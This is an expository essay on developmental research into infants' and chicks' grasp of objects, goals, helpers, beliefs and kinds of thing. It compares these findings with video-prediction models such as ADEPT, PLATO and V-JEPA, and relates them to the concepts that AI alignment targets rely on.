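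A one-way mirror created the illusion. The apparatus contained two identical alleys, and the infant saw one through the mirror or the other reflected in it, depending on which lights were on. When the screen reached the box, the experimenters switched the lights, so the infant saw the rest of the swing in the alley with no box. They had also switched the lights during the earlier trials so that the slight flicker would be familiar.

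An infant who had forgotten the box should look longer at the possible event, because the screen's shorter swing was new. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event, on all three pairs of trials and regardless of which event came first (p = 0.0004). When the box was out of the screen's way, another 22 infants showed no overall preference (p = 0.42). Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden box still exists, and where it is, for at least the three seconds the screen took to reach it.

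However, control infants who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials, even though nothing impossible was happening. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, returned to the original design, in which every infant had got used to the same movement, so the impossible event also had the familiar swing. They got each of 36 infants used to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at a block, or a full swing apparently through a block. They then tested every infant on all three, plus a short swing with no block. They concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked, which would mean that the method reveals little about what infants know about hidden boxes.

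Familiarity alone has trouble with the original control, where the full swing was just as familiar and the infants showed no lasting preference for it. Spelke adds that the findings about objects don't depend on looking times, because studies of reaching agree with them. Some of those studies have infants reach for things in the dark. (Baillargeon and colleagues had themselves objected to an early test of this kind, since a baby may just be finishing a reach that began while the lights were on.)

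### What infant studies can't settle

Even if the infants did expect the box to stop the screen, they had had plenty of time to learn this. By five months, a baby has been awake for well over a thousand hours, many times the 128 hours of footage that were enough for V-JEPA to beat chance.

Testing younger infants leaves less time for learning but doesn't rule it out. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used the same method with children one or two months younger, but they too had been looking at things since birth. Newborns can see a partly hidden rod as whole, but only if it moves in rapid jumps. They may fail other tests just because of poor eyesight. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on species whose young are active very early, concludes that the infant findings are compatible with early learning and with unlearned abilities, including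 ones that take time to mature.

Experiments on the "visual cliff" show that an ability can appear late without having been learned. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson and her collaborators covered a drop with glass and let animals choose which side to walk on. Rats raised in darkness avoided the deep side the first time they saw it. Cats raised in darkness walked onto both sides at first, then began to avoid the deep side over the next few days as their vision improved. The glass had held the cats up every time, so their experience had taught them that the deep side was safe.

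Nobody can raise a baby in a room where nothing ever passes behind anything else. Researchers can do it with chicks.

### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, incubated eggs in darkness and wore night-vision goggles to move each chick into its own chamber. The chamber had a display on each of two facing walls and contained no solid objects. They fed the chicks grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. Newly hatched chicks imprint on the first conspicuous thing they see, which in nature is usually their mother, meaning they become attached to it and follow it around. These chicks imprinted on a virtual object that moved around on the displays.

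In the first experiment, eight chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed object that was always in full view. In tests starting on day five, when a chick walked up to the object, two screens rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of it, and the object moved behind one of them. It stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera tracked the chick. The chicks spent significantly more time near the correct screen, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.31. Cohen's d is the average departure from chance divided by the spread among the chicks, and researchers usually call values above 0.8 large.

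In a harder version, one of the screens slid in front of the object and then slid back, taking the object with it. The chick could see that the place where it had last seen the object was empty, so it had to infer that the object had moved with the screen. The chicks again chose the correct screen (d = 1.45). In the first minute of hiding, all eight preferred it in the easier version and seven did in the harder one. By the second minute, the preference was weak.

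The second experiment tested whether chicks keep this expectation when their experience contradicts it. Eight new chicks watched their object go behind one of two screens thousands of times in four days. After a delay of up to 20 seconds, the screens dropped. Four of the chicks always saw the object where it had gone, while the other four always saw it behind the opposite screen, which it couldn't have reached by any continuous path. The object's location was equally predictable for both groups. The screens stayed up during the tests, so the chicks couldn't learn anything more from them. Both the first group (d = 2.29, p = 0.02) and the second (d = 2.00, p = 0.03) spent more time at the screen where the object had gone, although the second group had never seen it reappear there.

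Each group had only four chicks, but the chicks averaged more than 1,600 trials each, and all eight preferred the natural screen during the first minute, so there is little doubt about how these particular chicks behaved. Having so many trials also makes each chick's score steadier, which raises d. The claim that the two groups behaved almost identically is weaker. With four animals in each group, a standard comparison would often miss a difference of two standard deviations, so the unnatural world might have weakened the expectation considerably, although it didn't reverse it.

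Other results with chicks are mixed. According to *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the species, chicks that had imprinted on a ball couldn't easily use the direction it was moving when it disappeared to work out where it would come to rest in some experiments. In others, they chose the correct screen. The review suggests that chicks do better when a task draws on their social tendencies.

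### How a good predictor would have behaved

If the unnatural-world chicks had been good predictors, they would have gone to the opposite screen. Suppose a learner initially believes that a natural world is a million times more likely than one in which objects swap screens, and allows for a 1% rate of exceptions in either. Each swap it sees is 99 times more likely in the swapping world, so after three swaps the evidence favours that world by about 970,000 to one. A fourth swap would outweigh the learner's initial belief, and the chicks saw thousands. A predictive model with no bias towards continuity should pick up the pattern at least as fast as this learner.

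The chicks' expectation therefore can't be just a strong initial belief that enough evidence would overturn. Perhaps they cannot represent the alternative, or they stop learning about such things very early. Or they may have learned to predict the swap, but some other process determines where they choose to stand.

Experience still affects object permanence in chicks. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that visibly moved discontinuously later had impaired object permanence. Chicks apparently need to see things move slowly along continuous paths. All the chicks in the two new experiments had seen such motion for four days, including those in the unnatural world, where the object jumped only while it was out of sight. So the first experiment rules out the idea that chicks have to watch things get hidden to learn about hidden objects, but not the possibility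 that they learn from visible motion and apply what they learn to hidden things.

If so, a model that starts without the bias has a good chance of learning it, since ordinary video is full of visible, continuous motion. Edited video helps less because objects jump or vanish at every cut. A model that learned the bias from video might also lose it after a few swaps, whereas the chicks did not.

### Training before hatching

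Wood and colleagues suggest that the bias could form inside the egg. Before an animal can see, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retina. Each wave is a connected patch with a boundary and moves along a continuous path, so the visual system's first input already resembles moving objects.

The developing brain also has a learning rule that favours continuity, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Under this rule, a connection from one neuron to another strengthens when the first tends to fire just before the second. If a wave passes over three neighbouring neurons, A, B and C, in that order, the connections from A to B and from B to C get stronger. After many waves, activity at A prepares the network for activity nearby at B rather than far away. In simulations, networks that combined such waves with this rule developed useful starting points for visual tasks. Wood and colleagues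 speculate that if a critical period then closes and the connections stop changing, later evidence can't undo the result.

An animal that learned this way would inherit a source of training data and a rule for learning from it, and its knowledge of objects would form before birth. This explains continuity better than permanence, because a wave never passes behind anything and so doesn't train the network to keep track of something that has stopped producing a signal.

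Wood and colleagues propose giving AI systems a similar "prenatal" phase, in which a network trains on internally generated waves before it receives any data from the world. This would be an easy way to supply the bias without coding in the concept of an object. Engineers might not want the bias to resist change from experience as strongly as a chick's does.

The chicks' behaviour could also come from a circuit that doesn't learn at all. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure called the optic tectum in birds, contains a map of the visual field and helps to turn the eyes and head towards whatever needs attention. The map might also store an estimate, for each direction, of how likely it is that something worth approaching is there. New visual evidence would update the estimates, and when part of the scene moved, its estimate would move with it. When an object went behind a screen, the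 chick would have no evidence that it had left, so the estimate would stay high and the chick would go there, even if the screen had slid to a new place. Thousands of swaps wouldn't change this behaviour, because evolution fixed the circuit's rules in a world where objects don't teleport.

This is a conjecture, but it fits some of what researchers know about the brain. Spelke writes that chicks represent objects mainly through the optic tectum, and suspects that all the core systems lie below the cortex. To her knowledge, nobody has recorded such activity in chicks or infants while they performed these tasks. Some evidence also suggests that chicks have more than a map of promising directions. A tracker of this kind can register an object's presence in a place, but it is less clear that it could register an object's absence. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*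 argues that representing an absence probably takes additional mechanisms, and reports that chicks can do it.

If the conjecture is right, a model without such a circuit lacks a reflex, but we can't infer from that what the model could learn. A chick might have both a reflex that keeps it near the screen and cortex-like regions that learn the rules of whatever world it lives in.

### Is "innate" an explanation?

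Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object to calling any of this "core". An ability present at birth has been developing since conception, through interactions between genes, hormones, outside stimulation and the brain's own activity. They think the label presents the outcome of that process as a starting point and discourages people from studying how the ability develops.

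They also deny that raising animals in isolation can show that an ability is innate. If the ability appears even when researchers withhold some kind of experience, this shows only that the experience probably wasn't directly involved. Results on animals also don't automatically carry over to people. A bird's wing and a human arm have a common origin, but their bones differ in important ways.

Spelke replies that Moore and Lewkowicz define learning too broadly, because if learning includes every functional change that results from experience, it includes concussion. She also objects that scientists can't be expected to rule out every kind of stimulation as a potentially crucial influence, since they can't study a living animal without a heartbeat. She counts a cognitive system as innate if it is working at the infant's first informative encounter with the things it applies to. By that definition,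 a bias that retinal waves helped form is innate, even though Moore and Lewkowicz's definition would count it as learned.

So part of the dispute is about words, but the two sides would look for different things. Vincent Reid, a psychologist who studies fetuses, points out that researchers have seen fetuses' eyes track a light on the mother's abdomen, so even a newborn may have had some practice at following things. Spelke doubts that visual learning in the womb contributes much, because rats and chicks that develop in darkness perceive the world at least as well as newborn babies do. She suspects that the most important experience before birth comes from inside the brain.

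If Moore and Lewkowicz are right, a randomly initialized network is a poor stand-in for a newborn, which has already gone through a long period of development. When such a network fails to learn about objects from video, it may only lack an earlier stage of training, so the failure doesn't show that engineers must build in the concept by hand. Some researchers have made a closer comparison by giving a network the same visual experience as a chick.

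### Seeing or thinking

Spelke once argued that infants grasp objects by thinking, with the same sort of system that adults use to reason about them. She now says she was wrong, and places core knowledge between perception and belief. Bai, Hafri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Core Perception* that it belongs to perception itself. They argue that adult vision represents persistence, cohesion, solidity and causal interaction, and that it does so as perception typically does, quickly, automatically, in response to specific sensory inputs and with little influence from what the person believes. In their view, many experiments that seem to show infants reasoning instead show them seeing, using mechanisms they share with adults.

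The vision scientist Brian Scholl had defended a similar view in a commentary on Spelke's book, with examples of how findings in each field could be used to predict results in the other. Adults have trouble visually tracking an object that splits in two. That finding led researchers to test infants, who lost track of quantity after seeing a cracker split. Adults' visual representations of particular objects can also survive interruptions of at least eight seconds, longer than the three seconds that infants in the swinging-screen experiment had to remember the box.

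Spelke's reply to Scholl came before Bai and colleagues' paper but applies to much of it. She argues that people are conscious of what they perceive, and their perception improves with practice, whereas core knowledge is unconscious and has the same limits in infants and adults. Navigation depends on remembering places that are out of sight, and social reasoning depends on invisible bonds between people, so neither looks much like perception. She suggests that when vision scientists find signs of core concepts in adult vision, they may be measuring perceptual activity that core knowledge triggers. The psychologist Susan Carey also classes core knowledge as perceptual, because its representations are like images, while concepts are more like sentences. Spelke answers that perception probably uses both kinds of representation, much as a graphics program produces pictures from code.

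Her best counterexamples concern places and people, so the perceptual account of objects remains fairly plausible. If an infant's grasp of objects is a product of vision, as that account holds, then a network trained to predict video is at least the right kind of system to develop it, and would not also need to learn to reason.

However, the result would be less useful as a basis for alignment targets. Someone who understands "leave other people's property alone" can apply it to a bicycle they have only heard about, and can work out that the bicycle still belongs to its owner after someone repaints it or takes it apart. A perceptual system that tracks connected, solid bodies for a few seconds can't do either, and would lose track of the bicycle once it was in pieces. The two accounts differ less here than they first appear to, because Spelke also thinks that children need more than core knowledge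 to form adult concepts, and that they get much of the rest by learning a language.

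## Which ideas about agents and kinds come early, and which have to be learned?

A baby who can follow a moving thing behind a screen may not know whether it is a dog or a shoe, or whether it is trying to get somewhere. Alignment targets depend on such distinctions because these targets are mostly about people and what people want. Some of the distinctions appear within days of birth, though often in a much cruder form than in adults.

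### What attracts newborns

Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, list several things that newborns prefer to look at. They look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, and longer at eyes that meet theirs than at eyes that look away. They also prefer biological motion, the way a living body moves. Researchers test this with two displays. One shows only a dot for each main joint of a walking animal, and in the other the same dots move without forming a body.

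Chicks that have never seen anything have similar preferences. They approach dots that move like a walking hen, and objects that change speed without a push. But dots that move like a walking cat attract them just as much, and the face of a polecat, which eats chicks, attracts them as much as a hen's. So the chick starts with a rough bias towards things that are probably alive, rather than with the category "hen" or "safe companion". In nature the nearest such thing is usually its mother, and the chick then learns what she looks like by imprinting.

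Newborns' tendency to turn towards faces is an innate learning mechanism that gives them far more data about faces than they would get by looking around the room evenly. A standard prediction penalty has no such bias because it counts every bit equally. Engineers could imitate the bias by choosing different training video or by giving more weight to errors on people, without telling the model what a person is.

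These preferences do not always show in behaviour. In *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth*, babies one to five days old watched moving faces for an average of 8.9 seconds and moving cogs and pistons for 8.5. The difference was not significant, though the researchers found that the babies' brains responded to the people.

### Goals

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward tested whether infants see a reach as aimed at something. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. In one test event, the hand followed its old path and grasped a different toy. In the other, it took a new path to the old toy. The infants looked longer when the toy was different, although a learner that tracked only the arm's movement should have found the new path more surprising. When a rod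 instead of a hand touched the toy, the infants showed no such preference.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, György Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a cartoon in which a small circle approached a large one, met a barrier and jumped over it. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers removed the barrier, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen that movement many times. A control group that had watched the same jump with no barrier in the way looked about equally at both.

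This kind of test distinguishes the person walking to a café from the marble in a bowl. Researchers have since adapted both infant experiments for AI systems.

Gergely and his collaborator Gergely Csibra interpret the result cautiously. To predict the straight path, an infant needs only the goal, the layout of obstacles and an assumption that agents act efficiently. The infant doesn't have to think that the circle wants or believes anything. A learner could therefore pass the test and still think of people only as things that move efficiently toward goals.

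Doing things seems to help infants understand what others are doing. Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, so Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham (2005) gave some of them mittens that stuck to toys. After a few minutes of catching toys, these infants looked longer in Woodward's test when the hand went for a different toy. Infants who took the test before playing with the mittens did not. It would be a problem for models that only watch if this experience were necessary, but Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke (2019) found that three-month-olds with no such training expected reaches to be efficient. The infants looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach, provided that the hand changed the object on contact. The effect disappeared when a short gap in space and time separated the reach from the change, and there was no clear effect when the person just picked the object up.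 So three-month-olds may understand an action more easily when they can see its effects, and catching toys with the mittens may have made those effects easier to see.

There is fairly good evidence that infants understand goals by the end of their first year. Elsner and Adam (2021), in *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events*, report evidence from both looking times and eye movements that infants predict the outcome of a simple grasp. Social experience may matter as well as motor experience. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* reports that, among 45 infants aged 10 to 12 months, experience of interacting with their parents predicted how they looked at intentional actions. Their looking in turn predicted how well they understood other people's minds at age four. These are correlations, so a sociable temperament or a talkative family could explain all of them.

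### Helpers and hinderers

An observer who recognizes goals can also see one agent help or hinder another. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character that tried to climb a hill and failed. A helper pushed it up, and a hinderer pushed it down. When the experimenters offered both, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

Critics suggested that the babies had just liked the way the climber bounced at the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effect of bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber gazed towards its goal, and concluded that the gaze drove the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and half of the infants (16 of 32)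 reached for the helper.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. Its preregistered study, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents, using the same videos in each. The social condition showed the climber. The control condition showed characters pushing a lifeless object up or down the hill, to check whether infants simply prefer upward pushes. The analysis included 567 infants, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. In the social condition, 49.34% chose the helper, and in the control condition, 55.85% chose the character that pushed upwards. Neither figure differed significantly from chance, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

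Even if only 150 of those infants had been in the social condition, the margin of error would have been about 8 percentage points. The study could have missed a slight preference, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as strong as the 26 out of 28 found in 2007.

Hamlin, whose original research was being tested, helped run the replication from the start. In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024), the psychologist Michael Frank, a founder of the consortium, praises her openness to a result that calls some of her own work into question. He thinks the 2007 finding may have been a false positive or had a hidden flaw, but he thinks it equally possible that the new videos were a poor way to bring out the preference, perhaps because they were too fast. All the babies saw the same videos, so testing more babies that way can't settle which explanation is right. Frank admits that the second explanation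 isn't comforting either, since a group of experts had tried to design a version that worked.

Hamlin has since reported new positive results. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), Woo, Tsang and Hamlin showed infants a puppet show over video calls, in which one rabbit returned a bear's lost ball and another ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of 24 infants looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Woo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis that still finds an overall preference for helpers after including the failed replications, although small studies that find nothing often go unpublished. According to the notes for the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), Hamlin has recently had trouble replicating classic findings in the laboratory but not online.

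Geraci and colleagues, including Hamlin, showed babies about five days old two looping videos of plain grey balls, side by side. In one, a ball twice started up a slope and slipped back, and another ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. The babies looked at the helping video for 45.6 seconds and the hindering video for 30.1 seconds. When the first ball never moved by itself, another group of babies showed no significant preference overall. A repeat of the helping experiment gave almost the same times, and so did an experiment in which one ball approached or avoided another. In the original helping experiment and each of these two, 14 of 18 babies preferred the friendlier video.

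That is too consistent to put down to chance, but there are other reasons for doubt. In the first helping experiment, the whole preference came from the first of two trials. In that same trial, babies in the control group looked longer at the downward push, so something other than helping was affecting them. The repeat had no control group, because Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns. It would also be odd for five-day-old babies to have a preference that hundreds of older babies didn't show. Geraci and colleagues accept that the babies might be responding to one agent moving in line with another, which would be a social response but not a moral one.

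Even infants who prefer helpers have a fragile idea of what a helper is. Woo and colleagues also showed 11-month-olds a rabbit that acted the same way four times and did the opposite once. When the odd act came last, the evidence that infants preferred the more helpful rabbit was mixed, and they may not have noticed the change. When it came first, they showed no preference. Adults routinely judge that someone is kind on the whole despite a lapse, and an alignment target that refers to trustworthy people would rely on such judgements.

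*From action to ethics* instead argues that children's moral understanding develops gradually within their relationships, and that care for others helps make their thinking possible rather than being added later. If so, experiments in which children watch puppets are unlikely to reveal much about that understanding.

### Beliefs

Knowing someone's goal isn't always enough to predict what they will do, because they may be wrong about where things are. In the standard test of whether children understand this, a character puts a toy in a box and leaves, and somebody moves the toy to another box. Asked where the character will look, most children under about four choose the box that now contains the toy. Scott and Baillargeon argue in *Early False-Belief Understanding* that children understand false beliefs within their first year, and show it when the test doesn't require them to answer questions.

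In one of the best-known studies of this kind, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) found that just before a character acted, 25-month-olds looked towards the box where the character would wrongly expect an object to be. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) tried twice to replicate this in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, and failed both times. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original videos. Only about half of the children looked to the right place even when no false belief was involved, so the test can't show whether they understand beliefs.

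ManyBabies therefore ran an easier test of whether toddlers distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) found that 703 adults made the distinction in their eye movements. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not make it in the predicted way, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated actions from goals. The toddlers in the main study may not understand ignorance, or they may understand it but not show it in where they look. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out that larger samples don't show whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion.

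*Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2023) still provides some positive evidence. In the study, someone wanted a toy, and the toys then switched boxes. If two would-be helpers had seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. If neither had seen it, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the toy used to be, who had meant to help but was mistaken about where the toy was. Judging helpers this way seems harder than telling knowledge from ignorance, so the finding is difficult to reconcile with the ManyBabies result unless eye movements are a poor measure.

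Language appears to help children develop the understanding that they later show in words. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up while a new sign language was forming there. The oldest signers had few signs for mental states and often failed a false-belief test that used pictures. Two years later, they had learned more of these signs and did better on the test. A model that predicts text is trained on a great deal of talk about what people think, which is missing from silent video that shows only what people do.

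### Kinds of thing

Recognizing something as an object doesn't tell an infant what kind of object it is. Jenkin (2020), in *The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition*, explains that the early object system applies solidity, continuity and its other principles as a package, so infants who see that a thing doesn't hold together also stop expecting it to move continuously. This makes "object" a real category, since infants can infer the other properties from one. But the system doesn't use information about kinds.

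Fei Xu and Susan Carey (1996) studied when infants start using kinds to count objects. A toy duck, for example, came out from one side of a screen and went back, and then a ball did the same on the other side. An adult would conclude that there were two objects behind the screen. When the screen dropped to reveal only one, 12-month-olds looked longer, but 10-month-olds did not. The younger infants could keep track of two objects, since they were surprised to find only one if they had first seen both toys at once. But they apparently didn't treat the difference between a duck and a ball as evidence that there were two objects.

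Later work by Xu, Carey and Nina Quint suggests that the 12-month-olds were using kinds and not just noticing a difference. Infants that age didn't infer that there were two objects when they saw a red ball and then a green one. But the age at which infants succeed also depends on the task. Teresa Wilcox and Baillargeon found that younger infants could use appearance to tell objects apart when the events were simpler.

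Words can make the ability appear earlier. Xu (2002) repeated the screen experiment with nine-month-olds. They expected two objects if an adult called one "a duck" and the other "a ball", but not if the adult called both "a toy". Two different tones didn't help either. Infants seem to take two names as evidence of two kinds, which would rule out many of the meanings that Quine's linguist has to consider.

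People may be an exception. Luca Bonatti and colleagues (2002) found that 10-month-olds did infer two objects when one was a doll with a human face and the other was an ordinary toy. The distinction between human and non-human may therefore be among the first distinctions of kind that infants use, well before the one between ducks and balls, though it leaves out most of what adults mean by "person".

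### Concepts that need conceptual change

Carey argues in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that children can't build every adult concept by combining ones they already have. Her main example is number. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four" but hand over a random number of fish when asked for three. At first the words are placeholders, and the child knows only their order. Over the next year or so, the child learns what "one" means, then "two", then "three". Then, often at around three and a half or four, the child works out that each word in the list means one more than the word before it, and so learns the meanings of all the other number words they can recite in order.

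The psychologist Lance Rips and colleagues object that a child could only draw this conclusion if they already had the idea of a series that keeps going up by one. On their view, the counting list may help children express the concept, but can't be its source. Language still seems to matter for using the concept. The Pirahã, a people of the Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults can match a row of objects they can see, but make mistakes when they have to remember how many there were.

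Carey's work on biology deals with concepts closer to alignment targets. Preschool children often say that the sun is alive and that plants are not, because they haven't separated being alive from being active. Many also think of death as a kind of sleep or as life somewhere else. During the early school years, they learn that the body uses food and air to keep itself going. They then count plants as living and understand death as the point when the body stops working for good.

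Translating between these ontologies is harder than in de Blanc's corridor example. The child's word "alive" covers two properties that adults distinguish, so no single adult word matches it. A video model might also develop a concept closer to "active" than to "living", because activity helps predict the next frame. Telling such a model to keep people alive could then amount to telling it to keep them moving.

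### Categories that vary between cultures

Some adult categories differ even among people who perceive things alike. Barbara Malt and colleagues (1999) asked speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese about 60 household containers. The three groups largely agreed about which containers were similar, but their languages divided them differently, so "bottle" and "jar" had no exact counterparts. A model could therefore match human similarity judgements very well and still put the boundary of a word's meaning in the wrong place.

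Moral categories vary too. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) told people in ten societies about wrongs such as taking someone else's bag at a market. People in Los Angeles judged taking the bag deliberately much more harshly than taking it by mistake, while in a Fijian village intention made little difference. So humans may not share a single boundary for "leave other people's property alone" that a model could find.

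The table puts eight concepts roughly in the order in which something close to the adult version is secure.

| Concept | Earliest evidence | Role of experience and language | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded object | Birth, for some moving displays | Motion matters; no language needed | Strong |
| Self-moving thing | Birth, in babies and chicks | Chicks need no visual experience | Strong for a preference, weak for a category |
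| Hidden object | First days in chicks; 3.5 to 5 months in infants | Chicks need not have seen anything hidden, but had seen continuous motion | Strong in chicks; good but disputed in infants |
| Goal | 3 months in some tasks; 6 to 12 months more widely | Acting on things helps | Fairly strong by 12 months |
| Kind of thing | 9 months with names; 12 months without | Names help; many boundaries vary by language | Moderate |
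| Belief | Before 2, disputed; about 4 in spoken tests | Language helps | Weak before 2; strong at 4 |
| Person | Faces at birth; human as a kind at 10 months; a living, mortal being in the school years | Learning about minds and bodies | Strong for faces; moderate for the rest |
| Moral categories | 5 days, disputed | Relationships, language and culture | Weak in infants; strong that adults vary |

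Most of the important words in alignment targets belong near the bottom of the list, with the concepts that come later. "Don't harm a person" requires the concept of a being that can be hurt and can die, and a distinction between harming someone and merely getting in their way. "Property" depends on rules that nobody can see, and "report what actually happened" requires some understanding that the listener could form a false belief. The experiments on newborns therefore provide the least evidence about the concepts that matter most for alignment targets. Children seem to learn many of these concepts by talking with other people, and language models can at least learn from written records of such talk.

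## Can a model learn about objects from video, and how much must be built in?

Objects are probably the category that a model has the best chance of learning from silent video. Newborn animals keep track of objects without language, and nearly every video is full of them. The models researchers have tried differ most in how much engineers built in. Some engineers built in both the objects and the laws of their motion, while others supplied only video and a training objective.

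### Models that start with objects

ADEPT is the most heavily structured of these models. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) presented it as an account of what infants expect. Its first part, a trained network, finds the objects in each frame and reduces each one to a crude shape, either a large thin slab or an ellipsoid, so a toy duck and a shoe both become ellipsoids. This discards what kind of object each one is, much as young infants seem to when they track objects, but it lets ADEPT handle objects it has never encountered.

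The second part is a physics engine, like the software that moves objects in a video game. ADEPT runs it on many slightly different guesses about the scene at once. When the next frame arrives, the guesses that fit it gain weight and the poor ones drop out. If a ball rolls behind a screen, it stays in nearly every guess because the engine keeps simulating it. If the screen then falls and there is no ball, hardly any guess fits, so the surprise score, the negative logarithm of the probability ADEPT gave to the frame, rises sharply.

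ADEPT distinguished impossible events from possible ones better than chance in all eight test scenarios, including two versions of the swinging screen. None of the comparison networks without explicit objects did so. But ADEPT's engineers built object persistence into its physics engine, so its success shows only that objects plus ordinary mechanics are enough to produce an infant's expectations, not that a model could learn them.

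PLATO, the model in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022), has no physics engine. It receives the outline of the visible part of every object in every frame, with labels that link the outlines of the same object across frames. One network compresses each outlined object into 16 numbers. A second network learns to predict every object's numbers in the next frame from those of all the objects in earlier frames. PLATO therefore has to learn how objects move and whether they can pass through one another, but it doesn't have to learn which parts of an image make up an object or that a ball that reappears is the same one that disappeared.

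The test was unusually strict because the possible and impossible videos in each set contained the same frames, and even the same pairs of neighbouring frames, in a different order. A model that only compared each frame with the one before could not tell the possible versions from the impossible ones.

To test whether representing objects separately helped, Piloto and colleagues also trained a network that described the whole scene with one list of 128 numbers, instead of PLATO's eight lists of 16. PLATO picked out the impossible videos 89% of the time for continuity, and between 66% and 73% of the time for inertia, persistence, solidity and unchanging shape. The single-list network averaged 71% on continuity and 69% on inertia, with large differences between training runs. It performed at chance on the other three concepts, although it had about four million more parameters than PLATO.

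PLATO needed only 28 hours of video to do well, but without any training it showed no surprise, even when given object outlines.

Piloto and colleagues suspect that objects help so much because they keep the model from learning regularities in a form too closely tied to the training scenes. In preliminary trials, where the training videos looked much more like the tests, the gap between networks with and without objects was considerably smaller. So a network without objects can pick up some of these regularities from similar examples, but has trouble carrying them over to new scenes. PLATO did carry them over to ADEPT's swinging-screen videos, which had unfamiliar shapes. With no further training, it was right 97% of the time in the long version and 79% in the short one.

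### V-JEPA, step by step

V-JEPA gets no outlines, no labels and no physics. Training blanks out a large block of the picture for the whole length of a clip, and the predictor has to work out the summary of that block from the encoder's summary of the rest. To check the answer, a second copy of the encoder summarizes the undamaged clip. The penalty is

‖p(f(x)) − f̄(y)‖₁,

where x is the damaged clip, y is the missing part, f is the encoder, p is the predictor and f̄ is the second copy. The bars with the subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers.

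An encoder that gave every clip the same summary would minimise this penalty, because prediction would be perfect, but it would be useless. The second copy helps to prevent this because training doesn't adjust it to reduce the penalty. Its settings are a running average of the encoder's, updated at each step by the rule θ̄ ← αθ̄ + (1 − α)θ. The target therefore changes slowly, and the encoder can't lower the penalty by moving the target towards the prediction. In practice this usually prevents the encoder from giving every clip the same summary, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

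Garrido and colleagues ran the infant-style tests on V-JEPA without changing the trained model. The model gave the impossible video the higher surprise score in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated scenes. The figure was 66% on GRASP, which covers more physical concepts, and 62% on InfLevel, which is more realistic.

VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did only slightly better than untrained networks. The language models couldn't produce a surprise score, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. Both language models are now several generations old, so their results are a poor guide to what language models can do today.

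V-JEPA learned some concepts much better than others, so averages obscure large differences. The table compares a smaller version of the model, trained only on instructional videos, with untrained networks.

| Concept | Test set | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Object permanence | InfLevel | 72.1% | 52.5% |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7% | 54.1% |
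| Continuity | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Continuity | GRASP | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Shape constancy | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Support | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The untrained networks sometimes score above 50% because some test sets contain superficial clues. V-JEPA did not significantly outperform them on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel, on collision or colour constancy in GRASP, or on gravity in InfLevel.

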